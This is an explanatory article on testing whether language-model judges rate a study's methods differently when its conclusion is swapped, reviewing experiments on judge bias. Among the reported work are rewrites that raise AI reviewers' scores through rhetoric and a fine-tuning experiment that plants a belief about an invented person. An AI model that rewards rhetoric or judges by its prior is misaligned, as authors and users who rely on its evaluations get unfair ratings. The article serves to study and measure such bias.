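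Jern and colleagues don't claim that the Stanford students reasoned like this, only that the results can't rule it out. The explanation works only if each camp thought the experts were against it, and nobody asked the students whether they thought so. There is some evidence that people can follow similar logic when they have nothing at stake. *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, 2025) tested 314 adults on a problem about diagnosing an invented disease, in which conflicting test results should strengthen a person's first opinion. Of those who saw such results, 44.8% became more confident, compared with 30.5% of a control group. But the average change in confidence was about the same in both groups, so people moved apart less than the ideal calculation required.

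Rational readers of this kind can't expect their trust in a study to rise or fall on average when they see its result. Before the reader in the first example sees the result, there is a 72.4% chance that it will raise their trust to 0.79 and a 27.6% chance that it will lower it to 0.46. The weighted average is 0.70, the same as their starting trust. A reader who can predict that their trust will fall on average should lower it now. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst objects that real opinions often drift in predictable directions, which the usual rational models can't explain. Dorst's *Rational Polarization* argues that such drift can be rational when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the right response to it isn't obvious. Ambiguity might justify some shifts in a reader's overall impression of a study, but it is hard to see how it would justify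 a shift in a power calculation.

### Separating wishes from expectations

This makes it harder to detect motivated reasoning by swapping a study's conclusion. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, call the design "outcome switching" and argue that it often can't isolate the effect of what people want to be true, because swapping the conclusion changes other things that affect reasoning. One likely example is how well the conclusion fits the reader's prior beliefs. To a firm supporter of the death penalty, a study that finds no deterrence is both unwelcome and improbable, and either could lower its rating.

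The objection has less force for a question with a fixed answer. If a reader gives two different answers about the statistical power of the same 200-person sample, at least one is wrong, whether the answer changed because of what the reader wanted or what the reader expected. Tappin and colleagues' point then affects only how we explain the error.

Two older experiments, both described by Gerber and Green, come closer to separating the effects of expectations and wishes. Koehler gave people beliefs about invented scientific issues, in which they presumably had little stake, and they still rated research as sounder when it agreed with those beliefs. Kunda (1987) did roughly the reverse, choosing coffee drinkers and non-drinkers who had similar opinions about whether coffee was harmful. Women who drank coffee were less convinced by evidence that it harms women. Expectations and wishes each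 seem able to shift people's judgements on their own.

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2022) designed an experiment in which expectations should have no effect. He asked Americans factual questions with numerical answers, such as the US murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Participants gave a median guess, a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A message then told them that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from either a source that was always right or one that was always wrong. Participants estimated the probability that it came from the accurate source, and had a chance of a bonus that grew with the accuracy of their answers.

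The design puts every participant in the same position as the reader with a prior of 0.5. A participant who honestly reports their median thinks the true value is equally likely to be higher or lower. They should therefore expect both an accurate and an inaccurate source to say "higher" with probability 0.5, so the message gives them no evidence about which source sent it. A participant who trusts one message more than the other must have some other reason.

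Of the 987 participants who passed the attention checks, Thaler's main analysis used the 897 who preferred one party to the other. They judged a message that suited their party 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from the accurate source than one that didn't (standard error 0.6). The gap was statistically significant on eight of nine political topics and larger among stronger partisans. On neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, trust in the messages fell between these two levels. A second experiment a year later gave the same main results.

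The gap could have arisen without motivated reasoning if participants consistently misstated their medians in the direction their own party disliked. Thaler found no sign that they misreported guesses to earn more points, though he couldn't rule out every kind of honest error. The experiment is good evidence that wishes affect people's trust in a source, but the source was a one-line message, so it doesn't measure how much wishes change people's ratings of a study's methods.

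Thaler's gap is also fairly small compared with the gap that expectations alone can produce. In the invented example, a reader with no preferred conclusion had a gap of 34 percentage points. A large gap in trust therefore doesn't prove motivated reasoning unless the researcher also knows the reader's prior.

### Which ratings may change

If a reader can work out a rating from the methods section and a calculator alone, it must stay the same when the result is reversed. If the rating depends on something the reader can't see, it may change by the amount that Bayes' rule gives. If a rating combines both kinds of judgment, or also covers the value of the result, nobody can say exactly how much change is legitimate.

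| What the judge rates | May the rating change? | Examples from the crime study |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stated in the report, and anything that follows from them | No | The power of 200 people to detect a fall from 45% to 30%; whether the design included random assignment; whether the researchers wrote the stopping rule in advance |
| The chance of an unseen flaw | Yes, by a computable amount | Whether the researchers matched names to police records correctly; whether they really followed the stopping rule |
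| Broad impressions | Unclear | Overall quality; how rigorous or convincing the study is; how serious a known weakness is |

Precision also belongs in the first row when the report gives a standard error.

To calculate the permitted change in the second row, a researcher needs the judge's prior, its estimate of how many such studies are sound, and its estimate of how often sound and unsound studies support the claim. The researcher has to collect these figures before showing the judge the result, because figures given afterwards could be fitted to the rating. The calculation only tests whether the rating is consistent with these figures, so a judge with a baseless prior of 0.99 can pass and still rate the study unfairly.

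Questions in the third row are common in peer review, and researchers can often replace them with more specific ones. "Was the sample large enough?" has a fixed answer once researchers specify an effect size and a target power. They can split "How convincing is this study?" into separate questions about the stated design, the chance of a hidden error and whether the conclusion is true.

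## How a conclusion-swap test is built and scored

A researcher can turn the crime study into a test with little extra work. Most of the questions should have answers that don't depend on the study's result. *Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to grade published clinical studies. The most common problems it found were in statistical power, selective reporting and planning the analysis in advance. The system links each judgement to the passage it is based on. A conclusion-swap test could require the same, which would make it harder for the model to answer from a general impression.

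### The procedure

1. Choose or invent a study with a modest effect and some real weaknesses, and describe its methods in enough detail to judge them.
2. Write the twin by swapping the two groups' numbers and the few words that state the direction of the effect. The sample size, the size of the effect and the p-value stay the same.
3. In a separate session that doesn't mention the study, ask the model how probable the claim is. This gives its prior.
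4. In a new session, show only the introduction and methods and ask for a results-blind rating.
5. Ask for a rating of each version in its own fresh session. A model that sees both versions together can notice the swap and make its ratings match.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with a sentence that gives the user's stance, and then with the opposite stance.
7. Repeat every request many times, because a model can answer the same request differently, and repeat the test with reworded versions of the report.

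The model's prior determines which twin counts as agreeing with it, so a mistake in step 3 can reverse the sign of the result. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the probability of biological hypotheses, first with no evidence and then after each of up to 16 experimental results. Half of the hypotheses were true, but ordinary models generally gave probabilities that were too low. A stated prior of 0.4 may therefore not mean that a model leans against a claim. To check which way it leans, a researcher can ask about "the policy cuts crime" and "the policy raises crime" in separate sessions and compare the answers. Igoe and colleagues measured belief in hypotheses, so their experiment can guide step 3 but not the ratings.

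### Calculating the agreement gap

Call the two averages in the agreement gap A (the result agrees) and C (it conflicts), and the average results-blind rating B. Then:

agreement gap = A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)

The first bracket measures leniency towards welcome results, and the second measures harshness towards unwelcome ones.

Suppose a model believes that rent support cuts crime and rates a study's methods from 0 to 10. In this invented example, its average rating is 6.5 when the results are left out, 6.8 when they show that crime fell and 5.6 when they show that it rose. The agreement gap is the 1.2 points between the last two ratings, made up of 0.3 points of leniency (6.8 minus 6.5) and 0.9 points of harshness (6.5 minus 5.6).

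The split between leniency and harshness is less reliable than the gap itself, because A and C come from complete reports of the same length, while B comes from a report without results, which a model may mark down for being incomplete. If this lowered B from 6.5 to 6.0, leniency would appear to be 0.8 and harshness only 0.4, though the gap would still be 1.2. Replacing the results with a notice of similar length explaining that the analysis isn't finished may help.

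Now suppose that paraphrasing the report without changing its result moves its rating by 0.2 points on average, up or down. The 0.9 points of harshness are well above that, but the 0.3 points of leniency are hard to tell apart from the effect of rewording.

A swap test can be badly misleading if it doesn't also measure how often paraphrasing changes the model's answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and a model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. The rate was 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence instead. When they repeated an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect models' medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing did.

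The test needs paraphrases as a control because repeating the identical request is not enough. Yang and colleagues found that the edit changed the output more than repetition did in 14 of 24 comparisons, but 12 of those 14 effects disappeared when they compared the edit with paraphrases instead. The paraphrase also has to change about as much text as the swap does. On one question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrased share of the text grew from 5% to 60%.

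Simply subtracting the 0.2 from the 1.2 would be wrong, because random changes from paraphrasing go both ways and largely cancel across many studies, while a double standard pushes the ratings in one direction. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping the sign of each change when there is a reason to expect a direction. When they swapped the gender in short biographies, one model's choice between "professor" and "nurse" changed only 0.7 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase, but its underlying scores moved consistently away from "professor" for women. Paraphrases can also change the meaning slightly, which makes the comparison too strict, so a gap no larger than the paraphrase effect may still be real.

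### Adding the user's stance

Step 6 gives six average ratings for each study. The table continues the invented example.

| What the user says | Crime fell | Crime rose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about their own view | 6.8 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| "We hope the policy works" | 7.0 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| "We hope to show that it doesn't" | 6.5 | 5.8 | 0.7 |

The average of the last two differences is 1.2, which is the agreement gap for the model's prior. The gap for the user's stance is the average of the two ratings where the conclusion agrees with the user (7.0 and 5.8) minus the average of the two where it conflicts (5.3 and 6.5), which is 0.5. In this example, both the model's prior and the user's stance affect the ratings, but the prior has the larger effect.

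Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda (2025), in *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?*, used a similar design with real sociology articles. They asked ChatGPT to score each article in five roles, ranging from a follower of the article's school of thought to a hostile opponent. Telling a model to play an opponent is much stronger than hinting at what the user hopes for, so a researcher should test the two separately.

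### What can spoil the test

A model that recognises a famous study may recall the real result and treat the reversed version as a mistake, or repeat experts' criticisms of the original. Invented studies avoid this problem. With real studies, researchers can remove identifying details. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025), an experiment on exaggerated claims in medical abstracts, used versions without titles, authors, journal names or trial registration numbers. A model may still recognise a study from its methods. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) describes two checks for memorised abstracts. One compares how easily a model predicts the text with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink it. The other looks for a link between an abstract's publication date and its difficulty for the model.

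Swapping the numbers can also make a result implausibly large. If a treatment cuts deaths from 40% to 5% in the original, it raises them from 5% to 40% in the twin, and a properly supervised trial would have been stopped long before that. It is then reasonable for a model to rate the twin's account of its methods as less believable. Test designers can address this by using modest effects and asking the model, in a separate session, how plausible an effect of that size would be in each direction.

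Reversing a result may also change the wording, since researchers tend to describe successes more warmly than failures. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, had two models rewrite 120 machine-learning papers, with instructions to preserve the content. Model reviewers' overall scores rose by an average of 0.29 points for versions that emphasised the reported comparisons and fell by 0.30 for versions that played them down. After any rewriting, papers with low original scores also tended to gain points, and those with high scores tended to lose them. A twin made by rewriting a published paper could therefore get a different score because of the rewriting alone. It is safer to write both twins from one template and change only the numbers and the words that state the direction of the result.

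Scores near the top of the scale leave little room for leniency. If the results-blind rating is 9.5 out of 10, a welcome result can add at most half a point, so any bias will show up mostly as harshness toward unwelcome results. This is a risk because models tend to be generous reviewers. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model contained phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution", compared with 44 of 192 human reviews.

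Studies of middling quality help, and so does a stricter prompt, which lowered overall scores by 1.36 points in Li and colleagues' experiment without consistently changing how strongly the reviewers reacted to rhetoric. The model can also compare papers instead of scoring them. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that direct scoring by GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, inflated ratings by 2.13 points. Elo ratings, which come from many pairwise comparisons, were only 0.67 points too high and agreed with human scores about as well as the direct scores did. In a conclusion-swap test, the researcher would have the model compare each twin with the same third study, since comparing the twins with each other would reveal the swap.

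A gap of zero can also mean that the judge ignores methods. Dycke and Gurevych (2026) found that flaws in a paper's logic had no significant effect on automatic reviews. So the test needs a planted-flaw control, such as a version of the crime study in which people chose for themselves whether to take the rent support. Each twin should have its own flawed version, because a model might notice the flaw only when the conclusion is unwelcome. The drop in rating caused by the flaw also gives a scale for the agreement gap. If letting people choose their own group lowers a study's rating by 2 points, a gap of 1.2 means that an unwelcome conclusion lowers the rating more than half as much as a serious error does.

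To isolate the effect of the prior, a researcher needs some topics on which the model has none, such as whether an invented mineral makes an invented moss grow faster. If the ratings of those twins still differ, something other than the prior must be the cause, perhaps a general preference for reports that something works. Subject matter can also change how a model handles the same logic. In *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026) gave models sets of conflicting constraints and asked for the answer that satisfied the most constraints. Claude Opus 5 found it in 96% of cases when the constraints were stated directly, but when they were written as laboratory reports, it often chose the answer that better matched expected biology. GPT-5.6 Sol, which found the answer in 90% of the direct cases, was less sensitive to the change. The researcher should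 still run step 3 on invented topics, since a made-up name may resemble a real drug.

Some models refuse to answer. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, gave ten models the materials from four political experiments and left a model out of an analysis if more than 10% of its answers were missing. This rule excluded Claude 4.5 Haiku from all four. If a model refuses more often for one version of a study than the other, the remaining ratings are no longer comparable, so a report of the test should give the number of refusals for each version.

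### What to record besides the rating

A score from 0 to 10 is easy to average but doesn't show what the model objected to. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) examines ratings, outcomes and the themes of written criticism separately, because models can differ in severity and in how they use a scale.

Written criticisms are more informative than ratings because a researcher can check each one against both twins, and they can reveal a double standard even when the ratings are equal. Counting criticisms isn't enough, because a model may list three weaknesses by default, however it rates the study. A researcher can also grade each criticism's severity, perhaps as critical, notable or minor, the three levels in a prompt from *Tampered ML* (2026). The grader shouldn't know which result the study reported, so the researcher has to remove any mention of it from the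 criticisms first.

The ratings can also be inconsistent with the criticisms. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) used a third model to compare the explanations that old and new versions of a judge gave for their scores. It separated cases where the score changed but the explanation was the same in substance from cases where the judge cited different defects. The same distinction would be useful here to separate a scoring problem, where a model finds the same faults in both twins but marks one lower, from an unequal search, where it finds extra faults in one twin.

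The sample size that a model would require is perhaps the cleanest outcome. Given an effect and a target power, capable models will probably calculate the same correct number for both twins, so the researcher should also ask a question with no single right answer, such as "What is the smallest sample you would find convincing?" If a model answers 300 people when crime fell and 900 when it rose, it requires three times as much evidence from the study with the unwelcome conclusion. Ratios suit these answers better than differences because a single reply of 10,000 would dominate an average difference.

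Accept or reject decisions matter most to authors, but they also reflect the importance of the finding and can hide differences in ratings. If the model accepts any study rated above 5, it will accept both twins in the worked example despite the gap of 1.2 between their ratings.

A model's scores and decisions don't always change together. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, gave model reviewers identical manuscripts with randomly assigned authors. Manuscripts attributed to less prestigious institutions got lower quality scores in every field. The effects on recommendations to reject were smaller, and most were no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

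### Experiments that change a single cue

Several experiments on LLM judges hold the text fixed and change one thing around it, which makes them useful models for a conclusion swap.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, changed only the question. They asked 14 judges whether a text was toxic and, separately, whether it was non-toxic, and did the same for truthfulness, grammar and whether an answer gave usable help with a prohibited task. A consistent judge should say yes to one question and no to the other. The most consistent, GPT-5 mini, contradicted itself 5.7% of the time on average, and the smallest Llama model did so 66% of the time. Llama models leaned towards answering yes to either question, and OpenAI's models towards answering no, though for most models the lean was under 3 percentage points.

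This experiment didn't change any study or conclusion, so it can't show whether a model favours welcome results. A tendency to answer "yes" should affect both twins about equally and mostly cancel out of the agreement gap. But it would create a false gap if the researcher asked whether one twin was sound and whether the other was flawed. It also distorts each individual rating, so it makes sense to ask whether the study is sound in half of the questions and whether it is flawed in the other half.

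Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, varied the supposed author of each statement. Four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model saw every statement under ten conditions, including one with no source, for a total of 192,000 ratings. Without a source, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of judge and writer. When Germani and Spitale attributed the statements to "a person from China", DeepSeek Reasoner's average agreement fell by 6.18 points overall and by about 24 points on international relations. Its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China".

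In its explanation, the model wrote that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, so it seems to have rated how well the opinion suited its author instead of the opinion itself. A study's conclusion could similarly lead a model to answer a different question from the one about methods. The experiment doesn't show that this happens, because the models rated their agreement with opinions, and the conclusion of each statement stayed the same.

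It also gives a reason for caution about results-blind ratings. Three of the four models agreed slightly more with statements that had no source than with the same statements attributed to "a person" or to a language model, so the blind rating did not fall between the other two. The same could happen in a conclusion-swap test if adding any result lowers the rating. Leniency would then be negative, and the researcher should report it that way instead of assuming that the blind rating lies in the middle.

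The most precise of these experiments, Popov's *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), changed only a filename. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon rated the writing quality of four unpublished texts from 0 to 10. The filename was either plain or named a supposed author, such as Chen, Sergey or ChatGPT. Popov registered the hypotheses in advance and chose texts that were "not very good" to keep ratings from reaching the top of the scale. All 10,944 ratings fell between 2.5 and 6.8.

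In Popov's experiment, a filename that labelled a text as the work of a language model lowered the average rating by 0.09 points for GPT and 0.20 for Gemini, and raised it by 0.12 for Claude. These differences were highly significant, but only because there were so many ratings. A conclusion-swap test with as many ratings could easily detect a gap of 0.1 points, so the researcher must also decide whether a gap that small matters. The experiment shows that an apparently trivial cue can move a rating by 0.1 or 0.2 points, but it can't show how a conclusion affects a methods rating, because the models were judging prose and the filenames contained no findings.

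The effects on individual texts were often larger than the average effect. Gemini rated texts by "Chen" only 0.05 points lower on average than texts by "Sergey", but it rated "Chen" 0.24 points higher on an answer to an exam question and 0.35 points lower on a book extract. Popov then repeated the experiment with 90 texts written by language models. A consistent preference for some labels explained about 63% of the label-related variation for GPT and Gemini, but only 18% for Claude, and the rest depended on the text. A conclusion-swap test might likewise find an average gap near zero when a model has large gaps in opposite directions on different studies, so the researcher should report both the average gap and how much it varies across studies.

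This variation also affects how many ratings the test needs. Based on a pilot, Popov planned 152 ratings of each text under each filename, or about 600 per filename, to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points. With the same spread, about five ratings of each twin would be enough to detect the gap of 1.2 in the worked example. But repeating the test on one study shows only how the model treats that study. For an average over several studies:

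standard error of the average gap = √((τ² + 2σ²/n) / J)

Here J is the number of studies, n is the number of ratings of each twin, σ is the standard deviation of repeated ratings, and τ is the standard deviation of the true gap across studies. Suppose σ is 0.5 and τ is 0.3. Four studies with 152 ratings of each twin give a standard error of about 0.15, while thirty studies with 12 ratings of each twin give about 0.07 with 41% fewer ratings in total. Once each twin has about a dozen ratings, writing another study is usually better than collecting more ratings of the existing ones.

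## When the result contradicts what the model believes

No published experiment appears to have run a full conclusion-swap test on a language model. The closest experiments either vary something other than the result or measure a different kind of judgement.

Some studies edit a research paper without changing its finding. Howell and colleagues changed the listed authors. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) changed only the paper's statement about its use of AI. Model reviewers showed no sign of bias when the statement said AI had assisted, but all gave lower ratings when it said AI had done all the work. *Tampered ML* changes the method and shows no result, which is roughly the opposite of a conclusion swap.

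Other studies deal with belief but not with how models judge methods. Igoe and colleagues asked how probable a hypothesis was, and Pate and colleagues asked models for political opinions and ratings of arguments. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, models read a table of gun-control results, but the researchers had assigned them a political side. The closest match to a conclusion swap comes from a larger experiment on persuasion, which included a set of essays with the same structure and opposite conclusions.

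### Rating an argument by its conclusion

In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as judges of persuasive writing. They started with 1,263 claims, of which 442 were misinformation, 348 were harmful and 473 were matters of opinion. They built 27,756 arguments from these claims, with matching arguments for opposite positions.

In the simplest pairs, the two sides differ by one word. A model rated "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" 1 out of 7 for persuasiveness and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" 6 out of 7. Its explanation for the 6 cited the sentence's "reliance on evidence and scientific consensus", but neither sentence contains evidence, and human raters gave both a 1.

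The main comparison assumes that developers have trained models to disbelieve false or harmful claims. That is a safe assumption for claims about bleach, but it doesn't measure how strongly each model holds the belief. Asking each model for a probability would be more precise, and could show whether models with stronger beliefs also have a larger gap between their judgments of the two versions of a study.

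For each model, Zahraei and colleagues subtracted the average score of the original claims from the average score of their denials. On harmful claims, the difference ranged from 0.78 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.56 for Aya Expanse 8B. It was 1.57 for GPT-4o mini and 2.51 for DeepSeek v3.2, one of the few large models in the group. The largest difference in any category was about 3.4 points, more than half the range of the 1-to-7 scale.

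"Persuasive" is ambiguous, and a judge could reasonably expect a true sentence to persuade more people than a false one. Zahraei and colleagues therefore tried four versions of the prompt, including one that told the model to judge the rhetoric whether or not it agreed with the claim. None removed the gap on harmful claims or misinformation, and the instruction to ignore agreement widened the gap in 35% to 43% of conditions. For the finished version of Tulu 3, an open model, the gap on harmful claims stayed between 2.38 and 2.48 under all four prompts.

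The models' written reasons suggest that they usually detected the lack of evidence but didn't lower the score enough for it. Zahraei and colleagues examined cases in which eight models gave a bare assertion a score of 5 or more. In 88% of them, the model wrote that the sentence offered no evidence but still scored it highly. One explanation for a score of 6 described a claim as a "generally accepted truth" that "lacks supporting evidence or elaboration". In another 11% of cases the model appealed to a vague scientific consensus, and in 1% it cited specific studies or institutions that the sentence never mentioned.

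If models treat studies the same way, they could list identical criticisms for both versions of a study but give them different scores. A researcher who compared only the criticisms would miss the double standard. But a study contains much more to check than a single sentence with one obvious fault, so models could still search one version for faults more thoroughly than the other.

### Essays and debates

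Zahraei and colleagues then used 200 of the claims, half misinformation and half harmful stereotypes, to test other kinds of judging. Seven models rated the quality of essays that had the same structure but opposite conclusions. In a separate task, models scored two debaters whose speeches had the same structure, and the researchers swapped the order of the speakers to check that it didn't explain the scores.

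The table shows how many points the accepted side gained over the harmful one, for the four models with a published figure in all three tasks.

| Model | One-sentence claims | Well-written essays | Debate speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.86 | 3.40 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.57 | 2.76 | 2.05 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.83 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.68 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

These models are almost indistinguishable on one-sentence claims, but on essays their gaps range from trivial to huge. A model's bias in one kind of judgement is therefore a poor predictor of its bias in another, and the essay figures don't show how large the gap would be for a rating of sample size or controls.

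The essay gap also has a more innocent explanation than the gap on bare claims, because "quality" is broad and a judge might count a defensible conclusion as part of it. The figures in the table come from harmful stereotypes, so a model may be marking an essay down for being offensive rather than wrong. Few studies of rent support or blood pressure would provoke that reaction.

Asking a model to explain its reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias, and increased it in 40% of conditions across the essay, debate and fact-checking tasks. OLMo's debate gap on harmful claims rose from 0.36 to 2.86 points, and its reasons referred to factual accuracy instead of how well the debaters had argued.

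### A belief about someone who doesn't exist

On most of these claims the belief is also true, so the models could be judging by what is true rather than by what they believe. To separate truth from belief, Zahraei and colleagues invented a Dr Soriel Anvik and trained one copy of OLMo 3 7B on 1,002 documents that praised him and another on 836 documents that criticised him. Since Anvik doesn't exist, neither copy could be more accurate about him than the other.

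After the favourable training, the score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and the score for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. The critical training had the reverse effect, with the score for "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" rising from 1 to 7.

Those are the most striking cases. On average, the favourable training raised scores for simple positive claims by about 1.2 points and lowered scores for the stronger negative arguments by about 1.1. The critical training raised scores for negative claims by 1.3 points and lowered scores for positive ones by 1.7. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the critical training ran through its documents 500 times, against 40 for the favourable training, and updated the whole model rather than a small added part.

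Still, this is the best available evidence that a belief can cause a model to rate an argument differently. The researchers chose which belief to put into the model, and the ratings shifted to match it in both directions. A comparable experiment on how models judge methods would train a model to expect an invented drug to work, then show it trials of the drug with opposite results.

Ordinary training may also add to the effect. Tulu 3's developers released versions of the model from several stages of its training. Its gap on misinformation was 2.44 points after it had learned from example answers, 3.29 after preference training, and 3.14 after the final stage.

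### Trials of bowling balls and mustard gas

In medicine, language models have been found to accept too readily studies that contradict their strong beliefs. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, took reports of real randomised trials and replaced only the name of the treatment, leaving the methods and numbers unchanged. The new treatment was a made-up word, a real but usually unsuitable medicine, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or illicit substance such as mustard gas.

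This resembles a conclusion swap because the methods stay the same while the finding changes from plausible to absurd. The made-up words are the control, since a model has no prior belief about whether "blirbex" lowers blood pressure.

Nine models, among them GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several versions of Llama, answered questions about 203 such comparisons. They could say that the outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, or that they were uncertain. Without the trial reports, the models were more often uncertain about the strange treatments. With the reports, they mostly gave the answer that the original trial supported, about as often for toxic substances as for made-up words. Even when the prompt told them to be sceptical, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers rose by as much as 13 percentage points on average.

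Models occasionally objected. One reasoned that cocaine had no place in a treatment for HIV and that it must "question the validity and reliability of the article's findings". This is a proper way to treat an implausible result, as evidence of a hidden flaw. Another model instead decided that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. When models were given the reports, up to 80% of their responses about toxic treatments showed no recognition that anything was odd. Mo and colleagues also had two small models answer from memory, then showed them their own answers alongside the trials. This made the models slightly more uncertain, but they still tended to follow the trials.

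The question began "Given these studies", and the user didn't ask whether the trials were any good, so a model that simply reported the findings was arguably doing what the user had asked. The same model could accurately report that a trial found mustard gas lowered blood pressure and then, if asked, give the trial's methods a 2. These results therefore don't show that priors have no effect on how models handle studies.

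The wording of the task probably explains much of the contrast with another of Zahraei and colleagues' experiments, in which seven models were given a document that supported a false claim and asked to check the claim. By their measure, Gemma 2 9B overrode the document in favour of its trained belief 90% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 89% and OLMo 3 7B only 19%. The aim of fact-checking is to establish what is true, so overriding a document that supports misinformation may be the right thing to do. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, likewise found that models often relied entirely on stored knowledge in problems that required several steps of reasoning from a new premise.

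So the same model might repeat an implausible result in a summary but dismiss it in a review. To learn how a model treats such results, a user would need to test the request they plan to make.

### Keeping an answer after the evidence changes

Two experiments from the summer and autumn of 2026 tested whether models give up a conclusion when later evidence counts against it. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, August 2026) gave nine models rules that hold unless there is an exception. For example, a model might learn that members of an invented species normally glow, that Kitylu belongs to the species, and then that Kitylu is an exception. Formal logic determines the correct answer at every step, and the invented names keep a model from using what it knows about real animals.

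The "prior" here is the model's own previous answer. When a model had just said "yes" to a conclusion, Sadhu and colleagues compared how often it handled the next fact correctly if that fact supported the conclusion and if it defeated it:

bias gap = accuracy on supporting facts − accuracy on defeating facts

If a model gets 90 of 100 supporting updates right and 60 of 100 defeating ones, its bias gap is 30 percentage points. Sadhu and colleagues also calculate an odds ratio, which would be 1 if there were no difference and is (90 × 40) / (10 × 60) = 6 in this example. Nearly all of the models were biased towards supporting facts on this kind of problem.

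The gap alone is weak evidence that the models judged evidence unfairly. A program that always answered "yes" would get every supporting update right and every defeating one wrong, producing the largest possible gap without considering any evidence. The problems were also hard. GPT-5.1 gave the right conclusion 64% of the time on the easier set and 55% on the harder one.

After each update, Sadhu and colleagues also asked whether the new fact had strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or made no difference. Several models correctly answered "weakened" but then kept the conclusion, so they can't simply have misread the fact. They may have used "weakened" in its everyday sense, in which a weakened conclusion can still be more likely than not, but under the rules of the test an exception defeats the conclusion outright. Similarly, models in the persuasion experiment acknowledged that a claim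 had no support but gave it a high score.

DERELAB does not test how a model treats a study that conflicts with what it learned in training, because it deliberately uses made-up species. Chauhan (2026) tested such conflicts in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, using simulated physical worlds. Each world came in a familiar version and a slightly altered twin. For instance, gravity weakens with the square of distance in the familiar version and with distance to the power 2.3 in the twin. An agent running on Claude Code received a table of observations with neutral labels and had to work out the law.

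Chauhan planned 60 runs, but only 22 had been graded when the paper came out in September 2026, and only two of those were in familiar worlds. The agent found the law in both. In the 20 runs in altered worlds, it found the law in five, and in eight it produced a law that predicted new data well enough. Chauhan explicitly declines to attribute the difference to a conflict between the agent's prior beliefs and the altered laws. Two runs are far too few for a comparison, and Chauhan had not finished checking whether the observations contained enough information to reveal the altered laws.

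In the altered gravity worlds, the agent recovered the unfamiliar exponent in four of five runs. In one of them, it rejected the familiar law because it noticed that the orbit itself was slowly turning. So the agent could abandon a very well-known law when it found a clear reason to in the data.

With air resistance, the agent recovered the altered law in only one of five runs. In one case its own analysis put the exponent at about 1.54, close to the true value of 1.6, but it reported the familiar exponent of 1 on the grounds that this law was simpler. Because the simple law was also the familiar one, we can't tell from this run whether the agent chose it for its simplicity or its familiarity. The agent may have favored its prior over the evidence, but the simple law also predicted the new data within the test's margin of error, and many physicists would prefer a simple law that works.

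### Models and users who doubt the science

A model's belief can also conflict with what a user says. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (July 2026), Cheon asked Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B the same questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, varying the user's tone from neutral through concerned to strongly sceptical. Cheon wanted to know whether the models would shift to false balance, which means presenting a settled finding and its denial as equally credible.

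In general, the models didn't move towards the user's view. On climate change, Llama used nearly three times as many phrases asserting the scientific consensus when the user was strongly sceptical, rising from 0.066 to 0.185 on Cheon's index. Qwen's score rose by 0.054, though its tone was softer, and Mistral's hardly changed. A user who was merely concerned had almost no effect on any of the models, so they weren't just responding to strong feelings.

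Llama became more emphatic when answering a sceptic, possibly because a sceptical message also gives a model something to rebut. Cheon had another model compare Llama's answers in pairs, and it rated the answer to the sceptic as more assertive 63.6% of the time, a real but fairly modest difference.

The exceptions matter more to anyone who needs a model to hold its position under pressure. When a sceptical user repeated a myth, Llama's rebuttal became slightly weaker for vaccine myths but stronger for climate myths. Over five turns of growing pressure about climate change, Llama rebutted myths more firmly but stated the basic facts less firmly, and Qwen's answers weakened the most overall. Mistral, which had seemed unaffected by a single message, began to push back. A test with one message per conversation would have missed these changes.

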